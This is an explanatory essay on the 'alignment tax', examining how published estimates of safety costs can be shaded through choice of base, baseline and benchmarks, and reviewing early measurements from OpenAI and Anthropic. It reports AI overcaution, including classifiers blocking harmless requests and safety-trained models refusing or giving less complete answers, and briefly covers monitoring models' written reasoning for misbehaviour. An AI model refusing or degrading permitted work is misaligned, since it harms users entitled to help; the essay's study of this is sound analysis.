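# Are published estimates of the alignment tax honest or strategically shaded?

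## What the alignment tax is and how an estimate of it can mislead

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the disadvantage of a safer AI system compared with the same system without the safety measure. It can take the form of lower test scores, refused tasks, extra computing power, staff time or a later launch. Most published figures come from the companies and researchers who developed the methods being measured. These figures can be false, but a true one can also mislead, because anyone who measures the tax has to choose what to count and what to divide by. A shaded estimate is true as stated, but the publisher chose or framed it over other defensible figures because it suited them. Outsiders may be unable to tell a shaded estimate from an honest one.

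Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. The resulting model is powerful but awkward to use, because it continues text and does not reliably follow requests. The developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. Much of this fine-tuning relies on human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Running the finished model is called inference, and every answer uses computing power, or compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

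A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse or unwanted behaviour. Some safeguards are part of fine-tuning, while others work from outside the model, such as a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags requests or answers as risky. The system may refuse a flagged request or hand it to a weaker model, an arrangement called a fallback. A flag on a harmless request is a false positive, and false positives are one of the main ways the alignment tax affects ordinary users.

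### Where the term comes from

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary cites is from a talk the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where alignment means that an AI robustly tries to do what its operator wants.

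Yudkowsky had already estimated the alignment tax as extra time. In *aligning adds time*, a 2017 page on the Alignment Forum, he compared two projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing resources. One is in a hurry but careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and the other cuts every possible corner. He proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. He based this on analogies with space probes, secure operating systems and NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line, and offered no measurement.

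Christiano posted the diagram from his talk in October 2019 as *AI alignment landscape*. In a comment there for his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax in the diagram applies only to alignment, not to the separate job of making an AI competent. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to find the will to accept it or to do research that reduces it. The entry also describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. The tax is at its maximum when aligning a system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned AI and none.

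Definitions still differ in scope. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry counts any additional cost relative to unaligned AI. LessWrong warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since it should cover developer time, compute and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary counts only a cost to capabilities. A developer who spends a year and a large budget on safety without losing any benchmark points therefore has no alignment tax by Wiktionary's definition and a heavy one by the EA Forum's. Both statements are true, so a headline that reports either one without its definition can mislead.

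*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human feedback, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a version aligned enough to release. Leike said this took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and had since fallen to about three, because the team could reuse data and code. He did not expect that saving to last, since more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

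### Two formulas

The simplest way to put a number on the performance tax is to subtract:

performance tax = score without the safety measure − score with it

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus the same model's score after safety training. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is 3 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety training method for models that reason in writing before they answer, instead records a tax of zero unless reasoning performance drops. Applying that rule to each benchmark separately can raise the average tax. For example, if a model loses 4 points on one test and gains 4 on another, the average tax is zero when the gain counts as a negative tax, but 2 points when the gain counts as zero.

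Points on a benchmark are hard to turn into money, so Leike suggested a second measure. Find out how much extra inference compute the safer model needs to climb back to the old score:

compute tax = extra inference compute needed to recover the lost score ÷ inference compute used before

One common way to use extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n answers to a task and keeps the best one. If the safer model needs two samples on every task to match the old score, Leike calls that a 100% tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applies a similar idea to the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly, and that its reasoning was easier to monitor for misbehaviour. It called the extra inference compute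 a "monitorability tax".

This second formula measures the compute needed to recover a lost score. In the more everyday sense, compute overhead is the computing power the safeguard itself uses, such as for running a classifier over every conversation, as a percentage of some stated base. A system can have either kind of overhead without the other, and adding a classifier's compute use to a model's lost score takes some care.

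### Four samples on a tenth of the tasks

In his next example, Leike supposed that the safer model needs the best of four samples, but only on 10% of tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10% and got a 40% tax.

The 40% figure is right if the system answers every task once, then discards its answer on the difficult tenth and draws four new ones. If the first answer can serve as one of the four, only three samples are extra, and the tax is 30%. Averaging over all tasks gives the same result, since 90% of tasks use one sample and 10% use four, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 samples per task, against 1 before. Leike's first example follows this second rule. Drawing two samples on every task is a 100% tax only if one of them counts as the sample the model would have drawn anyway. The multiplication he used to get 40% would have given 200%.

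Other honest descriptions of the same arrangement give numbers further apart still.

| What the percentage counts | Arithmetic | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute on the affected tasks alone | 3 ÷ 1 | 300% |
| Extra compute over all tasks, first sample discarded | 0.4 ÷ 1 | 40% |
| Extra compute over all tasks, first sample reused | 0.3 ÷ 1 | 30% |
| Extra compute as a share of the new total, first sample reused | 0.3 ÷ 1.3 | 23% |
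| Tasks that need any extra compute | 1 in 10 | 10% |

None of these includes choosing the best of the four answers, which usually takes another model. They also leave out waiting time, which could be close to zero if the samples run in parallel. This is about as simple as a case can get, with one model, one remedy and no dispute over the facts.

### Choices that move a figure without a false statement

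The table is mostly about the base, the quantity that a percentage is a share of. Publishers have a similar choice when they report the effect of safeguards that act on requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, and a typical session has 20 requests. It blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, but if the blocks fall at random, it interrupts nearly 10% of sessions. If the blocks cluster on a few users, such as biologists, the share of sessions is lower, but those users fare far worse than either percentage indicates. The choice of base also matters for financial costs. Leike imagined automated alignment work that would come to 1% of a new system's development cost before any tax. A 1,000% tax on that work would bring it to 11%. A publisher could report this tax as 1,000% of the cost of the alignment work or as ten percentage points of the development cost.

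The choice of comparison model matters as much. The cleanest design is a paired comparison, which runs the same model with and without the safety measure and keeps everything else equal. Leike used the raw pretrained model as the baseline, and fine-tuning often looks like a gain by that comparison. For example, human evaluators preferred a small InstructGPT to a much larger GPT-3. But fine-tuning on human feedback trains a model both to follow requests and to decline some of them, and the gain from following requests can hide the loss from declining others. Leike acknowledged that the preference figures did not account for content restrictions.

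Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to separate the two. They compared each of four finished open models with a copy without the internal direction that drives refusals, so that both versions kept their helpfulness training. The altered copy is only a stand-in for a model that never had safety training, and the alteration itself could do damage. The researchers checked for such damage on ordinary tasks, and also repeated the safety training from scratch on matched models.

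They chose their benchmarks with equal care, for a reason that affects a large part of this literature. The usual practice is to test safety on dangerous prompts and usefulness on unrelated harmless ones, such as school mathematics. Harmless tasks of that kind rarely set off a safeguard. They can detect side effects of the training, such as forgotten knowledge, but they say little about what the safeguard costs when it is active. Yoon and colleagues used questions that sound dangerous and are not, in English and five other languages, 1,800 in all, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals wins. (Ties aside, two identical models would score 50% on that scale and not zero, so even a careful measure needs its definition beside it.)

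Many benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, cannot show an alignment tax because they don't measure usefulness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds that 24 report safety alone. Twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one measures excessive refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) ties the tax to "particular training and evaluation protocols" and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. That seems right, and it also means that an estimate from one protocol may not apply to another.

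An estimate of the tax also depends on how refusals are scored. Suppose the unprotected model gets 88 of 100 test questions right, while the protected model refuses 10, answers 90 and gets 81 of those right. If refusals count as wrong answers, the protected model scores 81% and the tax is 7 points. If the tester leaves refusals out, it scores 81 out of 90, or 90%, and the safeguard appears to have improved the model by 2 points. With a fallback, there may be no refusals to count, only weaker answers. Even without a fallback, counting refusals can miss much of the lost usefulness. Yoon and colleagues found that refusals accounted for little of it on two of their three tests. Where both versions answered, the safety-trained model tended to give less complete and less practical information, which a reader would probably not notice without comparing the two answers.

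Publishers also choose which costs to count. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the difficulty of implementing a method in its safety tax, along with any loss of capability, while many papers count only the loss. This choice matters because developers can reduce one cost by increasing another. Mixing general training data into safety training helps to preserve benchmark scores, as Sun and colleagues note, but it uses more compute and adds settings that someone has to tune, so the development tax rises as the performance tax falls. The definition can also change within a single publication. OpenAI introduces its monitorability tax as extra inference compute and later, on the same page, uses the phrase for a small loss of capability. OpenAI discloses that it leaves out the time users spend waiting.

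Finally, an estimate of the tax means little without a measure of how well the safeguard works. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, such as a maximum rate of violations on a named test. Without a target, a safeguard that does nothing would have the lowest tax. Similarly, in the comparison across languages, one of the four models, Qwen3, had a low Safety Cost in certain languages because its safety mechanism was failing to engage there. Anyone who saw only the Safety Cost would have thought Qwen3 was the best-designed model of the four.

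### Error, shading and deception

Any of these choices can be innocent. An engineer may report sessions because the company's dashboard counts sessions, or run the standard benchmarks because everyone else does.

Honest error is also common, and it can be biased in one direction without any intent. Yudkowsky's page describes how people planning a project tend to give their best case when asked for the normal case. He recalled an experiment in which students' best-case and normal-case estimates were indistinguishable, and the actual outcome was usually a little worse than their worst-case estimate. A team that believes in its own method may underestimate its alignment tax in the same way. Estimates can also be noisy. OpenAI trained each model in its monitorability comparison only once, so it could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

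A publisher deceives when it states something it knows to be false. Shading lies between error and deception, since each statement is true but the selection of them misleads. Shading differs from honest error in motive, which outsiders can seldom observe. They can observe what the publisher did with the figure, though, and five questions help them infer the motive from that.

1. Does the publisher disclose the base? A percentage with a stated denominator lets a reader recalculate it on another one. Without it, the reader cannot tell 30% from 300%.

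2. Did the publisher also release unfavourable figures? A company that prints its worst benchmark next to its best is at least not hiding the spread. Silence is weaker evidence, because the other measurements may not exist.

3. Does the error run in the publisher's favour? Leike's 40% is a useful small case. If it is a slip, it overstates the cost of alignment, an odd direction for someone at a company selling aligned models to shade in. One error in the convenient direction proves little either, but a long run of them is hard to put down to chance.

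4. Does an independent check agree? The check has to come from someone who neither built the safety measure nor gains from the result, and it has to measure the same thing. A different figure on a different base is not a contradiction.

5. Did the publisher correct the figure when challenged? This is probably the best evidence of intent, since by then the publisher knows about the problem. It is available only where somebody had enough access to raise the challenge in the first place.

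## Who gains from a low estimate and who from a high one

A reader has to know which direction a publisher would prefer to judge whether an error favours it. Most publishers of alignment tax estimates gain from a low figure, but some gain from a high one. A large AI company may want customers to see a low figure and lawmakers to see a high one.

### What each publisher wants

A company that sells a model with safeguards gains from a low estimate of their alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards at launch hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted, though Leike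 noted that they differed in other ways too. The stakes have grown since then. In September 2026, Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. They also had to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

This motive is weaker for tools that a company uses only internally. Leike thought that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because these systems don't have to compete for customers.

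Researchers who propose a safety method want others to adopt it, so they also gain from a low estimate. They usually choose the benchmarks and the comparison model. Less obviously, they benefit when competing methods in the same paper appear to have a high tax. Critics can gain from a high estimate, because a paper that uncovers a large hidden tax is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. Outside measurements are therefore not automatically neutral.

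A company facing regulation wants compliance to look expensive. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, warning that such rules would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). They claimed a very high cost but gave no figure. Companies in other industries have given lawmakers numerical cost forecasts, which people could later compare with the actual costs.

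A company that wants credit for restraint, or has a delay to explain, has a reason to give a high estimate of what it gave up, since a small sacrifice earns little credit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Elon Musk of xAI agreed publicly, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the calls to a wish to keep market dominance, and noted that the same companies were adding computing power and preparing share offerings. The newspaper has an obvious interest of its own, but the incentive to overstate a sacrifice exists whether or not it is right about the executives' motives.

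Finally, a company may want the cost of a rule to look bearable because its rivals would find the rule harder to meet. A company that runs its model on its own servers can put a classifier in front of every request. The developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that, because anyone who downloads the model can modify it. Hall makes this point about developer-controlled safeguards in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A classifier requirement might therefore cost an American company a few percent and shut out its cheapest competitors.

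Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big US companies are warning of risk just as competitors erode their commercial edge. The timing is weak evidence of motive, since rapid progress in AI would increase both competition and sincere worry.

Anthropic and OpenAI fit several of these descriptions at once. They can't serve all of their interests with a single estimate, but they can with several estimates calculated on different bases.

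### When readers can check the claim

Economists were studying what interested parties reveal long before anyone measured an alignment tax. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim after the sale. His example is a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to state the exact number. Grossman concluded that in such markets a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

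Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

To apply the argument to safeguards, suppose that any company's compute overhead is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 25%. Each company knows its own figure and wants readers to think it is as low as possible. Readers who know nothing more about a company assume its overhead is the average. Take three companies, one at each level.

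If all three stay silent, readers put each at 12.3%. The company at 2% can do better by publishing, so it does. Readers then know that the other two are at 10% and 25%, and their estimate for each silent company rises to 17.5%. That makes publishing worthwhile for the company at 10%. Readers can then infer that the last company is at 25%, so it gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

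### When readers cannot check it

Now suppose nobody can verify the reports and lying carries no penalty. If each company only wants its alignment tax to look as low as possible, all three will report 2%. Readers will learn nothing from the reports and go back to their earlier estimate of 12.3%.

Usually the two sides' interests overlap a little. A seller at 25% may not want customers to plan for 2%, because they would soon find out and leave. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this situation. Suppose each company wants readers to believe a figure 5 points below the truth, and does worse the further their belief is from that target in either direction. The company at 10% then wants readers to believe 5%. Since 2% is closer to 5% than 10% is, it copies whatever the 2% company says. The company at 25% wants readers to believe 20%, so it gains nothing by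 copying them. Only two reports remain believable: "low", which readers take to mean 6%, the midpoint of 2% and 10%, and "high", which they take to mean 25%.

If each company wants to look 10 points lower than it is, even that fails. The company at 25% wants readers to believe 15%, which is closer to 6% than to 25%, so it also says "low" and readers learn nothing from the word. If each company wants to look less than 4 points lower, all three can give exact figures and be believed.

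| Situation | Readers' estimate for the company at 2% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable reports, free to publish | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Uncheckable, each wants to look 5 points lower | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Uncheckable, each wants to look 10 points lower | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

Crawford and Sobel proved the general version. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which range the truth falls in, and under some further assumptions the reports become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer. So a phrase such as "minimal overhead" may be vague because readers would not believe anything more exact. The theorem still stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

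Most published figures fall between these extremes, because lying is possible but has drawbacks. The liar may face an audit, has to work to manipulate the numbers, and may dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that almost every sender exaggerates under these conditions. Readers expect this and correct for it, which penalises anyone who tells the truth. For example, if companies habitually publish two-thirds of their true overhead, readers will multiply by 1.5, and a company that honestly reports 10% will look as if it has an overhead of 15%. Kartik also found that the senders with the best news bunch together on the most flattering claims. An overhead cannot easily go below zero, so if many companies claimed about 1%, readers could learn little about which one has the lowest overhead.

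### Why unravelling fails in practice

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, many of them strong, and reviews many markets where disclosure is incomplete. For example, highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings, while average hospitals do not. Several of the assumptions do not hold for estimates of the alignment tax.

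Readers don't know which figures an AI company has. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody outside an AI company can verify that. A company that publishes nothing about false positives may be hiding a bad result or may never have measured them. Compulsory disclosure could make this worse. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

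In Milgrom's second version, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Shading an estimate is very similar. A reader who knows how many measurements there were can correct for the selection. Suppose the defensible ways of measuring one safeguard give results spread evenly between 5% and 15%. A company that measures once will publish 10% on average. If it picks n of these ways at random and publishes the lowest result, the average headline for the same safeguard is 5 + 10/(n + 1) percent, which is 7% for four measurements and 6% for nine.

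Checking a figure also costs money. Suppose a company considers the expense of publishing a verified figure as bad as looking 8 points worse. If every company is initially silent, the one at 2% gains 10.3 points by publishing, so it still does. The company at 10% would then gain only 7.5 points, so it stays silent, and readers put both silent companies at 17.5%, which is too low for the one at 25%. The outcome depends on how suspicious readers are initially. If they had taken silence to mean 25%, the company at 10% would have gained 15 points by publishing and would have done so.

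The simple theory ranks products on one scale, but one company may lead on compute overhead and trail on false positives. Each company can publish the measure on which it does best, leaving readers unable to rank them. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, even a firm with a good product may prefer not to disclose, although disclosure is free. A company's silence therefore doesn't always mean that its product is bad. Dranove and Jin explain that better-informed customers can set off a price war that hurts good and bad firms alike.

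Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had predicted these reactions accurately. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback about compute overhead, because the true figure seldom comes out.

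### Pressures towards honesty

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the temptation to mislead as strong as possible. AI companies do deal with the same customers again, so a figure that turns out to be false can lose them later sales. But reputation works slowly. Dranove and Jin describe research on certifiers (firms that rate other firms' products) which found that telling honest error from manipulation can take a long time. A certifier can build up trust with accurate reports and exploit it later.

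Customers can measure part of the tax. They can count refusals and time the answers on their own tasks, and compare the results with another company's model. They cannot see how much computing power a classifier uses on the company's servers. Published performance taxes should therefore be more trustworthy than published compute overheads, other things being equal.

Employees know about unpublished figures, and they can leave and speak out. Mills reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now openly criticises the leading companies. But his criticism is about the pace of development, and only the few people who worked on a particular measurement could reveal that it was shaded.

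Peer reviewers can ask for a missing comparison or a measure of uncertainty, but they see only the experiments that researchers submit. Companies also publish many of their figures in blog posts and model documentation that no outside reviewer has to approve.

Companies that sell shares can also be liable for misleading investors, which raises the cost of lying in Kartik's sense. A true percentage calculated from a flattering base is much harder to attack in court than a false one. Liability can even encourage a company to overstate its costs and risks in its filings, since investors seldom sue over a warning that proved too pessimistic.

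Outside evaluators could in principle replace estimates from interested parties. But Mills reports doubts about their independence, because some have close ties to the AI industry and the two groups share investors and funders. Other industries have had similar trouble. Dranove and Jin note that bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and that some car emissions inspectors pass failing cars to attract business. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much, because people tend not to discount biased advice as much as they should.

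### What honest and shaded reporting would look like

If a publisher shades its figures, the errors should favor its interests, which may change with the audience. The clearest sign would be a company that gives customers a low figure and lawmakers a high one for the same safeguard, without explaining the difference. For the same reason, a figure that goes against the publisher's interest deserves extra weight. A high figure from a company selling AI looks like an admission, but not if the company was seeking credit for its restraint at the time.

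When results get worse, an honest publisher keeps the same basis of comparison or explains why it changed, while one that shades its estimates changes the basis without explanation or stops publishing the series. The theory of unravelling, in which readers treat silence as a sign of a bad result, applies better here than elsewhere. A company that has published a measure once has shown that it can produce it, so its later silence is stronger evidence of a bad result than silence from a company that may never have measured at all.

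The precision of an estimate can also help reveal shading. In honest reports, precision should depend on how good the measurement was. Shaded reports would give exact numbers when the results are flattering and words such as "modest" when they are not. Shading should also be more common for parts of the tax that outsiders cannot check, such as server time, than for refusals, which any customer can count. That difference is weaker evidence of shading than it seems, because honest mistakes also last longer where nobody can correct them.

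Several of these patterns can arise without shading. Engineers often measure an alignment tax carefully only once they have set out to reduce it, and they write up the work when they succeed. Decreases in the tax would then be published more often than increases, even if everyone reported every figure they had. A company that shades its estimates would have other measurements from the same period that it left out, so the most useful cases for detecting shading are those where outsiders later obtained such measurements.

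## The first published estimates: InstructGPT and its successors

The first measurements of an alignment tax date from 2021 to 2023. Most concern a single technique, fine-tuning on human feedback, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the measurements are a poor guide to the alignment tax of safeguards in 2026. They are still worth studying because the researchers published enough detail for anyone to redo much of the arithmetic.

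### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a 2020 model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They had about 40 contractors write sample answers, many to requests from OpenAI's customers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. They then used the contractors' rankings of different answers for the feedback training.

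The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. But feedback training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added text from GPT-3's original training data to the last step of training. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a paragraph. "Examples" means that the prompt began with some solved questions.

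| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With old data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
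| HellaSwag, examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the old data recovered most of the loss in every row but one. On DROP without examples, it recovered about 2 of the 14 points lost, which left the score 45% below GPT-3's. In their main text, Ouyang and colleagues illustrated the recovery with scores from prompts that included examples, where it looks better, but also acknowledged that the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. They printed the full results in an appendix. They had used DROP and SQuADv2 to choose how strongly to mix in the old data, so one would expect the recovery to be strong on those two.

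The repair also made the model less truthful, which these benchmarks do not show. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common falsehoods, GPT-3 answered 28% truthfully, the feedback-trained model 76%, and the model with old data mixed in 71%. When the researchers added an instruction to answer carefully and admit uncertainty, the feedback-trained model scored 94% without the old data and 61% with it. So the team recovered benchmark points partly by giving up truthfulness, one of the aims of the training. The researchers report these figures in the appendix, but in the main text they mention only that the smallest repaired model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

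However, the benchmarks may overstate what customers lost. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their requests, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The reading tests also score replies by their overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses points.

### Two costs for one project

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation used for training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a computer performs in a day at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60, and training a separate model that only imitated the contractors' answers took 4.9.

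60 ÷ 3,640 = 1.6%

(60 + 4.9) ÷ 3,640 = 1.8%

OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives "less than 2%" for both compute and data, which fits. Much of that compute probably went on the repair, since mixing in old data doubled the training time of the last step. The announcement calls the added data "a small fraction of the original data". It was small compared with GPT-3's training set, but large compared with the feedback training, since the team used eight old examples for every round.

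Leike, who helped lead the project, guessed 5–20% in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, but that figure is for total development cost, including staff and contractors. The 1.8% covers only the training of finished models, not the failed and experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues said those runs were also a fraction of GPT-3's cost, but gave no number.

The two percentages also have different bases. InstructGPT's 1.8% is a share of GPT-3's training compute, while Leike's range is a share of GPT-3's development cost, which included staff and experiments. If the final training run made up, say, 60% of that cost, InstructGPT's compute would come to about 1.1% of it. If Leike's range is right, the published compute figure then covered between a twentieth and a fifth of what InstructGPT cost, and staff and experiments accounted for most of the rest.

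Both figures can therefore be true, although the top of Leike's range is 11 times the compute figure. The compute figure is more reliable because anyone can check the division, while Leike called his figure "pretty rough" and did not show how he calculated it. He also thought that most of the cost would be similar for a model ten times larger or smaller, so neither percentage can easily be applied to another model.

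### Anthropic's small and large models

Shortly before OpenAI published its measurement, Anthropic published one of a much lighter intervention. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began each request with a 4,600-word text containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They also trained models to behave as if that text were always there. Neither method used feedback training.

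Askell and colleagues tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two programming tests, the text made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, scores fell slightly at every size, though changing the format of the questions affected them much more. They warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

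In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models on two kinds of human judgement. In some conversations, paid contractors asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two. The team then compared the trained models with the raw models on seven benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, science and trivia.

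Bai and colleagues reported that small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'" from alignment training. The two largest models improved when prompts contained no examples, and neither gained nor lost when prompts included them. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

They disclosed several reasons for caution. Their multiple-choice format tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so it may have exaggerated the contrast between them. The feedback came mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited those models best. In programming, giving the raw model a few examples worked slightly better than feedback training, so the gain was real but could have been achieved without that training.

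Even with those caveats, the tax's dependence on model size matters when judging other estimates. Bai and colleagues pointed out that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Studying only large models can also mislead about small ones, so a company that reports the tax only for its largest model leaves it unknown for any smaller models it sells.

### GPT-4's exam scores and its confidence

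OpenAI made a similar comparison with a much stronger model in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams before and after feedback training. The average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially altered the model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The score on the writing part of the SAT, a US college admission test, fell from 90.9% to 84.1%, and the mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. The average tax is slightly negative if gains offset losses. It would be positive if the rule in *SAVeR²* were applied to each exam, because gains would then count as zero.

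OpenAI left out free-response questions because the way it collected those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Including them would have made feedback training look better, so the omission is hard to see as shading. But multiple-choice exams rarely give a model a reason to refuse, so the result is weak evidence of how much avoiding harm reduces a model's performance.

The exam average also doesn't reflect a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report for the finding that feedback training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

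Suppose two models each get 74 of 100 questions right, but one has an average confidence of 74% and the other 95%. They would get the same score on an exam, but a user would have much more trouble with the second, because its confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. Askell and colleagues had listed calibration as part of honesty, one of their three criteria for an aligned model, so this is a case of alignment training damaging alignment. Probably nobody intended it. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing, and developers seldom measure calibration.

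### An outside study

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at universities, measured the tax on models that anyone can download in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements that Anthropic had collected. As the model's answers earned higher ratings, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

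Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that feedback training can damage existing abilities, and with Anthropic's finding that small models perform worse after it. Lin and colleagues also extended their work to models with 7 billion parameters, but these are still smaller than the models in which Anthropic saw gains, so the work could neither confirm nor refute those gains.

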